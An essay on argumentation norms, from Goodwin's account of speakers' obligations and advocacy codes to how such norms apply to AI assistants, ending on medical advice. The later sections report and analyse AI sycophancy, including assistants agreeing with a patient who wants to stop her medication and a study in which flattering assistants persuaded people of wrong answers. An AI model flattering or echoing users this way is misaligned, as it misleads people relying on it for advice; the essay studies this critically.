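
If someone showed that arguing resolves disagreements, the designers of institutions would have a reason to encourage it, but Goodwin sees no reason why each arguer would have a duty to try to resolve them. She compares this to the economic theory of the invisible hand, according to which greedy individuals make society richer without meaning to. If the theory is true, a government might put greed to good use, but nobody is obliged to be greedy. The comparison is apt because she has heard pragma-dialecticians say that hostility is useful too, since people who want to defeat each other produce better arguments. Even if that were true, John would not have a duty to be hostile to Sally.

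She also argues that several sets of norms could serve the same function. Children can't survive alone, so every society needs people to raise them, but it can give the job to parents, older relatives or trained professionals. Likewise, others can test a claim only if someone defends it. We usually expect the person who made the claim to do this, but a society could instead assign the job to professional arguers or to senior members of the faction that the claim supports. Claims would get a defense under any of these arrangements, so the need for a defense doesn't settle who owes it, which objections they must answer or how thoroughly. A theorist might reply that making the speaker responsible works best, but Goodwin asks how the theorist knows this.

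This objection is persuasive against rules that divide up the work of testing a claim, but less so against rules that protect the test itself. A threat to harm the dog stops John from examining the claim about the barking, no matter who has to defend it. There may be many good ways to assign the burden of proof, but it is hard to think of one that lets either side silence the other.

### An ideal and a proper function

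Walton and the pragma-dialecticians can answer that their models are ideals, so it doesn't matter if real arguments often end in anger. Patterson's (2011) *Functionalism, Normativity and the Concept of Argumentation* develops this answer. He holds that a model can show what arguing might or ought to be, and that theorists don't first have to prove that people live up to it. But the model must be practicable, since one that only saints could follow would be useless. He also sees the fruitful use of Walton's model in computer science and law as a point in its favor.

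Goodwin had anticipated the answer and replied that an ideal needs a defense too. A theorist could defend one by showing that people already treat its norms as binding, or that an analyst who uses it can criticize a discussion better than a sensible person without any theory. She thought nobody had done either. This is a little harsh on the pragma-dialecticians. Their experiments had shown that people accept some of their rules, though they had not shown that following those rules resolves disputes.

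Calling the model an ideal therefore answers the complaint that real arguments often turn out badly, but it does not explain anyone's duties. An analyst can use the model to show that nobody tested Sally's claim properly without showing that John owed her a better test, just as a doctor can show that a man is unfit without showing that he has a duty to exercise.

Patterson explains these duties by proposing that arguing has a function, which he distinguishes from people's motives for arguing and from its effects. A mechanic who is too lazy to fetch a hammer might successfully hammer metal into place with a wrench, but the wrench is still a tool for tightening bolts. Similarly, arguing can have a function even if people argue for fun or end up furious.

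Patterson thinks the function of argument is *rational doxastic coordination*, which means bringing people's beliefs into line by exchanging reasons. He compares beliefs to maps that people have drawn from different positions. By arguing, they can explain why their maps differ and make them more accurate. It is enough if they understand each other's views better, even if they still disagree. The norms of argument are the practices that have helped people achieve this in the past. We can criticize a mechanic who mangles the metal for using the wrong tool, and we could criticize a seriously ill patient in the same way if she chose her treatment by holding a poetry contest.

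Patterson is right to separate motives and effects from functions. But arguing, unlike a wrench, has no designer whose intentions tell us what it is for. He infers its function from the fact that people in many cultures have kept arguing for centuries when they could have relied on storytelling or the word of an elder. This is some evidence that arguing benefits somebody. But we would also expect people to have kept arguing if it helped the powerful stay in power.

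The comparison with tools also leaves out the person to whom an arguer owes something. If Sally accuses John and then refuses to give reasons, she has wronged him, whereas a mechanic who ruins his own car has wronged nobody. Almost any gain in understanding counts as coordination, so many different rules would produce it. Patterson can explain what is wrong with a threat, which brings beliefs into line by force, but not who should argue first. He admits that he has only outlined his account and has not answered Goodwin's question about how we know that arguing does what he says it does. He also says little about the problem of deriving duties from facts, remarking only that he and many other philosophers reject the distinction between facts and values.

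### Obligations that speakers take on

Goodwin (2001), in *One Question, Two Answers*, calls her alternative a *design theory*. She treats arguing as a transaction in which people pursue their own projects among others who may not want to cooperate or even listen. Speakers overcome this partly by openly taking on obligations, which gives others a reason to hear them out.

Suppose John is about to shut the door on Sally. She tells him that she has written down every disturbance for three weeks, asks him to look at the list, and says she will apologize if he can show that another dog was responsible. She then has to produce the list and answer whatever he says about it. John has some assurance that she won't waste his time, and he will look unreasonable if he still refuses to look. Her burden of proof comes from what she said to get his attention, and neither of them needed to know the purpose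 of quarrels between neighbors.

People also design their talk to avoid obligations. Goodwin takes an example from Harvey Sacks about a suicide prevention line whose staff had trouble getting callers to give their names. In one call, the man who answered gave his name, which normally leads the other person to do the same. The caller claimed not to hear, so he repeated it. The caller merely said the name back to him, and the natural moment for exchanging names had passed. Sacks wondered whether the caller's trouble hearing was a way to avoid the exchange.

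Design theory fits how standards of proof vary outside formal institutions. Goodwin notes that a shred of evidence may be enough when two colleagues gossip about whether O.J. Simpson killed his ex-wife, but an American newspaper that prints the claim must at least not show reckless disregard for the truth. On this theory, the newspaper is held to a higher standard because putting the claim on its front page invites readers to rely on it, whereas a colleague who begins with "I heard that" promises very little.

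This account has difficulties too. Goodwin usually says that speakers keep their commitments because they would otherwise lose the trust they need. That gives no reason to keep a commitment to someone who is sure of not being caught. It also derives a duty from prudence, which she criticized other theorists for doing. It would be better to say that John gave Sally his time because of what she promised him. That is the ordinary reason for keeping a promise, and it isn't specific to argument.

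Goodwin claims only that some norms arise from speakers' efforts to win a hearing, so she can accept that others have a different source. A manager whose staff have to attend his meetings, for example, can get a hearing without promising anything. If all obligations came from efforts to win a hearing, he would owe his staff less than a stranger at the door owes a householder. Her account also requires a speaker who can take on obligations, and an AI system may not be able to.

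### What advocates owe

Advocates are a good test, because they openly take one side and may seem to owe their listeners nothing. In "Norms of Advocacy", her chapter in Blair and Tindale's *Rigour and Reason* (2020), Goodwin compared the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers with the codes of several public relations associations. Both professions need to reassure a suspicious public with rules their members can follow, so she considers the codes reliable evidence of what advocates believe they owe. They are weaker evidence of how advocates behave. The table summarizes her findings.

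| Obligation | Lawyers | Public relations professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Vigor for the client | Present the client's case with persuasive force | Pursue the client's goals vigorously |
| No known falsehood | May offer evidence that they doubt, but not evidence that they know to be false | Must try not to spread false information |
| Some support for every claim | May ask a court to overturn existing law if they have a serious argument | Must have evidence, for example, that a "green" product is good for the environment |
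| Protection of the forum | No bribing or intimidating of witnesses, jurors or judges | No lavish gifts or threats to journalists and reviewers |
| Openness | Usually obvious in a courtroom | Must reveal whom they represent |

On Goodwin's account, we can blame an advocate for not trying hard enough, but she does not break the first obligation by failing to persuade, and some great advocates know that they won't live to see their cause succeed.

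The duty to protect the forum partly serves the client's own interest. A company wants good reviews because customers trust independent reviewers. If customers find out that the company bought a review or threatened the reviewer, the review is worthless. Two public relations professionals made this point in a published discussion of a case about negative video game reviews. One added that customers often overlook a bad review but have little patience with people who try to manipulate them.

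These obligations give people a reason to listen even to someone who is plainly biased. They can assume that an advocate has made the strongest case she could without saying anything she knows to be false. If the evidence she presents is weak, she probably has nothing better. A reader of Takeda's advertisement for Rozerem can therefore suspect that the company left out how quickly the pill works because the figures were not impressive. The inference is riskier in court, where the rules may have kept a lawyer from using her best evidence, such as a knife the police found in an unlawful search.

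Goodwin's list may be too lenient about what advocates leave out. Volvo's true but misleading claim about how many of its cars were still on the road would meet her requirements for truth and support. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) asks for more. Its code, in *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, requires members to investigate whether the information they release is accurate. It also lists "lying by omission" as improper, such as withholding financial information and so creating a misleading impression of a company's performance. However, PRSA no longer emphasizes enforcing the code, though it may still expel members after a government agency has sanctioned them or a court has convicted them.

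### When no opponent is present

Lawyers normally don't have to volunteer facts that would hurt their clients, because they can expect the other side to bring them up. American rules make an exception for *ex parte* proceedings, in which a judge hears only one side. Suppose Sally's lawyer asks for an emergency order to keep the dog indoors at night, and John doesn't know about the request. The lawyer has learned that another neighbor blames the dog across the road. At a trial she could leave this for John's lawyer to discover, but at the emergency hearing she has to tell the judge, who must be fair to John in his absence and may have no other way of finding out.

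The North Carolina State Bar's *98 formal ethics opinion 1* concerns a lawyer whose client was claiming disability benefits. The client's own doctor had written to the lawyer that the client was not disabled. The State Bar decided that the lawyer did not have to hand over the letter, even though nobody represents the government at such a hearing, because the government agency had been able to prepare a written record beforehand and the judge had the authority to investigate the claim himself. This reasoning is somewhat optimistic, since a judge is unlikely to look for a letter that he doesn't know about.

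Theorists who start from functions can explain this exception well, because it is hard to make sense of without mentioning what a hearing is for. The lawyer has to disclose unfavorable facts to the judge only when nobody else can supply them. But the case also supports Goodwin's point that different arrangements can serve the same function. An opposing lawyer, an investigating judge or a candid advocate can each bring out the unfavorable facts. The purpose of the hearing shows that someone should do this, and the rules of the profession determine who. The lawyer is bound by those rules because she accepted them when she joined.

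### Corrupt and disputed institutions

The two views lead to different conclusions when an institution no longer serves its purpose. Zenker, van Laar and colleagues (2019), in *Goals and Functions of Public Argumentation*, observe that some apparent exchanges of reasons are really intimidation, bluffing or the exercise of power. Suppose a builder has bribed a town council to approve a new road, and the council then holds a public meeting to hear residents' arguments.

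A theorist who derives norms from functions first has to decide on the meeting's function. In practice, the meeting makes a corrupt decision look fair, and no theorist would say that residents argue well by contributing to that. The theorist will therefore appeal to what such meetings are supposed to do, which is to improve decisions. By that standard the council is clearly at fault, but what the residents owe is less clear, since nothing they say can improve this decision.

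Goodwin would look at the obligations each speaker openly took on. If the council promised to consider every comment, it has broken that promise. A resident who warns the meeting that the road will flood people's gardens still owes her neighbors some support for the warning, because she asked them to take it seriously. But if the council promised nothing and held the meeting only because the law required it, we have less to criticize under Goodwin's account, while the theorist who starts from functions can condemn the council whether or not it made a promise.

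Goodwin's view is easier to apply when people disagree about what an institution is for. A theorist who derives obligations from an institution's function can judge an interviewer who leaves a minister unchallenged only after deciding whether political interviews exist to make politicians justify themselves or to inform the audience. On Goodwin's view, it may be enough to know that the interviewer promised viewers at the start of the program to press the minister for answers.

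People can also disagree about which role a speaker should take on. Goodwin (2014), in *Conceptions of Speech Acts in the Theory and Practice of Argumentation*, examines a debate among natural resource scientists over whether it is appropriate for them to advocate. A biologist might, for instance, want a ban on fishing in a bay. If she says openly that she is campaigning for the ban, listeners can allow for her commitment to it. If she presents her case as a neutral report on fish numbers, she invites a kind of trust that an advocate hasn't earned. Even if she is open, whether she ought to campaign depends on what the public needs from its scientists, which is a question about the purpose of an institution.

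## When the activity is unclear: online forums and conversations with AI assistants

Listeners can hold the biologist to the norms for advocates only if they know that she is campaigning. Every norm that depends on the activity raises this problem, because nobody can apply the norm until someone has settled which activity is going on. A judge can settle this in a courtroom, but two business partners who start talking about their contract over lunch have nobody to settle it for them. If one of them says "I suppose I could live with 40%", he may be thinking aloud while the other hears an offer. They may also be partly thinking aloud and partly negotiating.

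Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, leaves it to the participants to settle which activity they are engaged in. On her account, people learn argumentative roles as they grow up and recognize them in how others behave. Someone who states a claim forcefully and attacks the other person's view is starting a contest. The other person can join in as an opponent, or invite cooperation by asking for help working out her own reasons. If the invitation fails, she can ask openly why they are fighting.

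Stevens holds each arguer partly responsible for the activity, since each has some influence over it, and holds the more powerful arguer more responsible. A doctoral candidate may not dare to ask an aggressive professor for a gentler discussion, so the professor has to consider whether a contest is fair. Once participants settle on an activity, they rely on its norms, so each has a reason not to change it without warning.

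A few people who can watch how the others react can settle on an activity more easily than dozens of strangers who come and go.

### Internet political forums

Lewiński (2010), in *Internet political discussion forums as an argumentative activity type*, studied forums accessed through Google Groups, where strangers wrote under pseudonyms and could join or leave at any time. Hardly any rules limited who could speak, for how long or in what order, and the users had no decision to make.

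*The Collective Antagonist* (2010), a paper from the same research, follows a thread from October 2008, when Barack Obama was running for president. A user called Mark attacked Obama's plan to raise taxes on businesses with revenues above $250,000 a year. He wrote that two thirds of those affected were small businesses, the backbone of the economy, which would have to cut staff or close. He added that Obama would also repeal the tax cuts of the Bush years and so raise everyone's taxes. Four people replied to him directly:

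- Gaar pointed out that Obama now said he would not repeal the tax cuts.
- Jenius called Mark's claims false and thought that a business earning that much should pay more.
- Hollywood asked how many small businesses made a profit of $250,000.
- Lone Wolf answered that the backbone of the economy had been heavy industry.

Lewiński calls such a group a *collective antagonist*. Its members attack different parts of the same argument without sharing a position. Gaar seemed to agree with Mark about Obama, while Jenius and Hollywood supported Obama and Lone Wolf rejected both parties. Each reply started its own discussion, and all four discussions faded out without a conclusion.

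The group tested Mark's argument more thoroughly than any of the four did alone. But Mark had to answer all of them consistently, while his critics could contradict one another. Lewiński concludes that a defender may be unable to meet such a multiplied burden of proof, however willing and competent he is. Forums also make the burden easy to evade, since anyone who runs out of answers can leave.

He mentions two remedies. A forum could hold back new objections until the defender has had a chance to answer earlier ones. This changes only the order of the discussion, so everyone keeps the right to object. Alternatively, it could accept criticism only from people who can defend a better position of their own. That goes too far, because it puts a burden of proof on anyone who merely doubts a claim. A reader with no opinion on taxes could no longer ask Mark where he got the figure of two thirds.

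A less drastic solution is to adapt the criterion for evading the burden of proof. On a forum, a defender should count as evading it if he keeps repeating his claim and ignores an objection that would defeat it, but not if he leaves a message unanswered because its objection repeats one he has dealt with elsewhere in the thread.

Accusations of misrepresentation are harder to judge. In *The Paradox of Charity*, Lewiński discusses a speaker who says that a weekend wasn't so bad because "some of us" managed to get a ticket. The speaker may want "some" to mean at least one, while a critic takes it to mean at least three. An analyst who gives one of them the benefit of the doubt denies it to the other.

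Lewiński argues that how charitably to read an unclear wording depends on the setting. Trials and blind peer reviews are *critical* contexts, where claims are tested strictly, so an unclear wording counts against the person who used it. Classrooms and chats between friends are usually *constructive* contexts, where the speaker gets the benefit of the doubt. An objection based on the same reading can therefore be a straw man in a classroom but fair in a peer review.

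Mark claimed that Obama would raise "everyone's" taxes. Jenius, who was living on a fixed income because of a disability, could have refuted this by pointing out that her own taxes would stay the same. That would be fair in a critical context, but in a constructive one she should first have asked whether Mark meant only that the plan would affect many people who were not rich. Nobody on the forum had the authority to say which kind of context it was, and the users may well have disagreed about it.

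They may not have needed to settle it. Lewiński wants analysts to turn to the context only when the two sides can't agree on an interpretation. Forum users have no time limit, so a critic can ask what an unclear claim means before attacking it. Once Mark has explained what he meant, a critic who keeps attacking the other reading is misrepresenting him in either kind of context. But whether critics ask first depends on the design of the forum. Stevens notes that Twitter discourages people from carefully asking what someone meant.

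Lewiński, in *Polylogical fallacies*, asks whether some fallacies are specific to discussions with more than two sides, and proposes the false dilemma as a candidate. For example, if Obama's supporters had treated everyone who criticized him as a supporter of his opponent, they would have excluded Lone Wolf's position.

### What kind of practice is a conversation with an AI assistant?

A conversation with a general-purpose AI assistant has only two parties, but it is even less clear what they are doing. The table describes it using the same grid as for other practices.

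| Part of the grid | Conversation with an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Initial situation | The user wants a fact, a text, help with a decision or just a chat; often nobody has expressed a doubt; the user decides what to do with the answer |
| Starting points | What the user has written; the AI company's rules; the instructions of any developer who built a product on the model, which the user may not see |
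| Argumentative means | Explanations, recommendations and drafts from the assistant; questions and objections from the user |
| Outcome | The user stops; the two need not reach a conclusion, and the user can start again at any time |

Each row resembles part of an established practice, but no single practice matches every row. As in a medical consultation, one side may know far more than the other. But a doctor has examined the patient and knows she has come for treatment, while an assistant may have only one sentence to go on. Public relations firms write persuasive texts for clients, but their clients don't also ask them for a diagnosis. A reference librarian will answer questions on any subject but would not normally argue with a reader about the answer.

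The activity can also change from one message to the next. Suppose Sally, whose neighbor's dog keeps her awake, asks an assistant why dogs bark at night. She then asks whether she should talk to her neighbor or complain to the landlord. Next she asks for a letter to persuade the landlord to act. Finally she writes that nobody in an apartment building should be allowed to keep a dog, and invites the assistant to prove her wrong. She has moved from information to advice, then to advocacy and debate, without announcing any of these changes.

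The activity also affects what the assistant should do with a given fact. Suppose Sally has mentioned in passing that the barking began when John started working nights. If she wants advice, the assistant should bring this up, because the dog may be lonely, and company might help more than a complaint. In a letter arguing her side, the assistant could reasonably leave it out. In the debate, she should expect the assistant to use it against her.

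Misreading a request can have practical consequences when an AI system acts as well as answers. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor at his university. His AI agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. He wants the host's agent only to look up the time, but if it treats the question as a task, it may ask the visitor and explain who wants to know and why. Older agent systems used different message types for questions and tasks. Agents that communicate in ordinary language have to work out which is meant.

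### Three ways to choose the norms

One way to avoid the identification problem is to apply the same standard to every conversation. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) does this with the rules of critical discussion. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" because they predict likely words without understanding them. Musi and colleagues want models to be *reasonable* parrots that question and challenge users and offer alternatives without pushing them toward a decision.

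Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the same issue in two ways. When a user wanted to convince her parents that she needed a new smartphone, ChatGPT suggested strategies such as showing responsibility and finding the right moment. When asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it listed considerations such as age, maturity and the family's finances. The researchers find the first answer unreasonable because ChatGPT did not ask how old the user was or why she wanted the phone, and gave only one side of the case.

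As an alternative, Musi and colleagues propose a prompt that divides the assistant into four characters. A Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points, a Cynical one rebuts her arguments, an Eclectic one offers other perspectives, and an Aristotelian one points out fallacies. They tried the prompt with three models. When the user said that all her friends had new phones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called this an appeal to popularity and asked what a newer phone would do for her education or safety. Llama 3.1 used only two of the four parrots. These were demonstrations, and they did not test whether anyone reasoned better afterward.

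The most serious objection is that the user did not disagree with ChatGPT about anything. She expected to disagree with her parents and wanted help preparing. The two answers differed because she asked for help with persuading in one question and for advice in the other, which is a good reason. Questions can improve such help, but someone who asks how long to boil an egg does not need a Socratic parrot to question them. If Musi and colleagues exempted such requests, they would have to decide which conversations call for a critical discussion, which is the identification problem again.

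In 2023 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed setting norms by domain of discourse instead. A model would follow the ideals of scientific discussion when discussing science and those of democratic debate when discussing politics, and it would have more freedom to invent when helping with a story. One advantage of this approach is that the subject of a conversation is usually easier to recognize than its purpose.

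But a domain is too broad to determine a speaker's obligations. A doctor's recommendation and a drug advertisement both concern health, but only the doctor has to present the alternatives. Sally's four requests are all about a barking dog. Some questions also belong to two domains. Whether a government should require vaccination depends partly on how well the vaccine works and partly on how much compulsion citizens should accept. A model could use scientific norms for one part of its answer and democratic norms for the other, but the right answer would still depend on whether the user wanted an assessment or a campaign speech.

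A third proposal sets norms by role or relationship. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. In 2025 Brian Earp and colleagues argued that the norms should depend on the relationship an AI system has or imitates, such as teacher and student. This proposal fits Sally's conversation better, because an advisor and an advocate have different duties even when they discuss the same dog.

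But someone has to assign the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the general-purpose assistant as an example of a role, but an assistant's job is to take on other roles when asked. A user may also treat an assistant as a friend when the company designed it as a tool. And an AI system may imitate a role without having what makes the role's norms work. For example, people can rely on a doctor partly because she could lose her license, but an AI system acting as a doctor has no license to lose.

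Still, the role proposal is the most promising of the three, because it ties duties to what the user is relying on the assistant to do. But it also needs a default role for the assistant when nobody has assigned one, and a way for both sides to tell when the role changes.

### Default roles in company rules

AI companies already choose defaults, and OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI presented a new version in February 2025, it compared its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps users make their own best decisions. OpenAI says that on contested questions the model should be objective by default and not steer users with an agenda.

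Users can change this role. OpenAI's chain of command ranks its own instructions first, then developers', then users'. Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that developers and users may override within fixed limits. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that version's rules by level. The user-level rules, which users can override, include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Sally can therefore ask for the case against dogs in apartments instead of a balanced overview.

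A developer can also change the assistant's role, for example by building an app for practicing debates. Sally would then be talking to a debater from the first message. If the developer does not tell her, she may mistake a one-sided argument for an assessment. By Stevens's reasoning, the developer is responsible for preventing this because the developer had more influence over the activity than Sally did.

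Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them. Its constitution, which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave, discusses how Claude should help all three and offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Claude presumably has to weigh a request to change roles in the same way.

Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed on political questions by default. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, the company uses both training and standing instructions to get Claude to avoid unsupported political claims and not come across as either conservative or liberal. It has also released a method for measuring even-handedness, on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. The Decoder suspects that the company is adapting Claude to the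 current political mood in the United States. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

Objectivity and even-handedness are different defaults. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the objective answer is no, and giving both sides equal space would mislead them. If they ask whether the state should require vaccination, an assistant can give the evidence and let them weigh liberty against public health. An even-handed assistant has to decide first whether a question is open, and people who disagree about the answer often also disagree about whether the question is open.

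### Can models work out unstated norms?

A default covers only the cases a company has foreseen. In other cases, a model has to infer from the conversation what people expect of it.

Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, tested whether models follow the social norms of different countries. They separated norms between people, which a model should know about, from norms that people expect the model itself to follow. For example, a norm about arriving on time at a party in Sudan applies to the guests, while the Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited also applies to an assistant. They generated 40 prompts for each norm and used other language models to detect violations.

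| Model | Norms for the model, country not named | Norms for the model, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country made almost no difference to these violation rates, so uncertainty about which country's norms applied was probably not the main cause. But these are older models, and human experts had not yet checked the automated judgments. The test also used recorded norms, which may have been in the models' training data, so it can't show whether a model could discover a norm that nobody has written down.

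Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room*. They invented a small debating community with 48 possible norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". The norms were arbitrary so that no model could have learned them in advance. In each run, the researchers gave the norm to two agents powered by GPT-5-nano but not to a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B.

All three worked on difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer did better when it could read the others' reasoning, but they shared it only if the newcomer's message followed the norm. Otherwise they answered "No response," so the newcomer had to learn the norm by watching the others and noticing when it got that reply.

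Newcomers largely failed when they had only a record of the last ten debates to learn from. Their accuracy stayed below 30%, much lower than when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that looked for the norm and edited the newcomer's message to fit it. This helped considerably, but success varied with the kind of norm and the component's underlying model.

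Next, they gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits. In one run, where the norm was to include a certain symbol, the component inferred that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. Children copy pointless actions too, but less when copying has a downside.

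To see whether models would do the same, the researchers limited each newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers kept copying the other agents, and with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the component, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than 50%. The limit itself may explain some of this drop, since some of the 48 norms concerned length.

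In some ways the experiment was harder than real life. The norms of a seminar or a consultation mostly serve a purpose, so a model that knows the purpose can guess many of them, but nobody could guess "brimble" that way. Still, the failure to separate norms from habits matters outside the laboratory. On a forum where many users insult each other, an agent that copies common behavior will conclude that it should insult people too, even if the regulars ignore people who are rude.

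The newcomers also couldn't ask what they had done wrong, whereas an assistant can usually ask what the user wants. If Sally writes "Tell me about banning dogs from apartments", it can ask whether she wants an overview, a recommendation or the best case for one side. Asking every time would be tiresome, but it is worth asking when a wrong guess would lead her to rely on a one-sided answer as advice.

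## AI assistants as advisors

Some requests make it fairly clear what role a user wants an assistant to play. Suppose Sally takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for high blood pressure. Her readings have been normal for months, but the tablets make her tired, so she asks an AI assistant whether she can stop taking them. She wants an advisor, and it seems natural to expect the assistant to tell her about the alternatives and their risks without being asked, as a doctor must.

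### Does the doctor's duty carry over?

The argument for this expectation has three premises:

1. Doctors must present the options unasked, with reasons for and against, because patients know too little to ask for them.
2. Users of AI assistants are in the same position, since an assistant can draw on far more medical knowledge than most of them have.
3. Anyone who gives advice across such a gap in knowledge has the duty that the gap creates.

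If all three are true, the assistant should tell Sally about her options and the reasons for and against each.

Doctors have a duty to present options partly because patients lack knowledge and partly because treatment requires consent. An AI assistant treats nobody, so it doesn't need consent. But Sally is worse off if she never hears that she could switch to another drug, whether a doctor or an assistant failed to mention it. The duty to present options therefore makes sense for an assistant even without the duty to obtain consent.

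The comparison between users and patients is harder to assess, because Sally also knows things that the assistant doesn't. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an Oxford-led randomized study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

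One likely reason is that models request too little information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases in which they had to request the clinical information they needed. The best model was 68.1% accurate. Models used about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 25.7% in the third, and several requested just one or two items before settling on a diagnosis. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians got 48% right, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns.

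An assistant also can't physically examine anyone, though this may matter less than it seems. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* mentions a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted after just reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. An assistant can take a history too, but it usually has no referral letter.

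Sally and the assistant each know things the other doesn't, and the assistant has even more to find out than a doctor would. It should ask her why her doctor prescribed the tablets and whether she has heart disease before it discusses what would happen if she stopped taking them.

The premise that anyone who advises across such a gap has this duty leaves open who counts as "anyone". A doctor owes Sally a list of treatments, but a friend who has read a lot about medicine does not. An assistant's lack of a medical license hardly reduces what it should tell Sally, because she has more need of reasons she can check when nobody has vouched for her advisor's competence.

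An AI assistant's lack of a license affects who can answer for bad advice. A model can't pay damages or feel the loss of a career, but its maker can retrain it and, depending on the law, may be liable for harm. The duty is therefore better described as the company's duty to build an assistant that presents the options.

Goodwin's account of obligations helps show when a company takes on this duty. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, designed it to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". A company that offers a product for this purpose invites people to rely on it. The case is weaker for a general assistant that someone happens to ask about a headache. But *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information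 in the past year, so companies have reason to expect such questions.

### How good is the advice?

ChatGPT Health did badly in the triage test, which used written cases. *CARE-Bench* reports that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Recommending too little urgency is the more serious error because it may lead to a death, while recommending too much mostly wastes time and money. Written cases also leave out follow-up questions that a real patient might answer.

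*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports an earlier study in which doctors judged 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions that patients might ask. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to the answers Sally would get today.

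Even a correct answer can be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* gives an example from May 2026 in which a dizzy user needed to answer one question before anyone could tell her what to do. ChatGPT-5.5 asked the question only at the end of a long reply. In a consultation, a doctor would have asked it first and waited for her answer.

Better design can help with this. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) imagine a 23-year-old woman who asks whether a retinoid, a type of acne drug, is safe. They illustrate how a model might help her rewrite the question to include the facts her safety depends on. One such fact would be whether she might become pregnant, because retinoids taken by mouth can cause severe birth defects.

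*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes the largest recent trial of AI assistants that help patients prepare for doctor's appointments. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States. Participants used either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of an assistant that led them through set steps. Independent clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's situation, and rated safety as similarly high in all three groups. Participants who used the structured assistants were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

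The participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether their appointments went better. But the study suggests a sensible role for an AI advisor. Sally could use such an assistant to learn which drugs to ask about, and her doctor could then examine her and make the final recommendation.

### Agreeing with the user

Sally might also write, "I feel fine and my readings are normal, so I don't need these tablets anymore, do I?" Her readings may be normal only because the tablets are working. An assistant that agrees with her because she seems to want it to is being *sycophantic*.

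Sycophancy is a failure only in some roles. If Sally asks for a letter arguing her case against her landlord, the assistant should take her side. As an advisor, it has to raise the objections she doesn't know enough to raise herself, which it can't do if it echoes her. The triage study cites earlier findings that models become less likely to recommend urgent care when the patient mentions that family or friends are not worried. An assistant may therefore agree with a patient who has talked herself out of going to hospital.

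Users can't easily protect themselves from an advisor that pleases them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. In the first two, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. For some participants, it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, for others in half, and for others in none. The fifth conversation tested how much participants relied on it by then.

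When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the strategies the researchers looked for in the conversations, flattery was the most strongly linked to success.

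This link does not prove that flattery changed anyone's mind. The assistants also used flattery to persuade people to change their answer, whereas a sycophantic advisor confirms what people already think. But the results on feedback are strong evidence that people don't notice bad advice just by talking to the advisor. Medical advice often comes without feedback. For example, high blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so Sally could stop her tablets, feel more energetic for months and conclude that the assistant was right.

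This also weakens the need to be trusted, which Goodwin says keeps speakers to their commitments. If users never find out that an assistant was wrong, neither the assistant nor the company that made it loses their trust.

It is less clear how much people trust assistants to begin with. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's, but most of these experiments measured only intentions. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on AI advisors 83% of the time and on human advisors 65% of the time. The human advisors were other participants, so people may still trust their own doctor more than an AI advisor.

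### Advertising in ChatGPT

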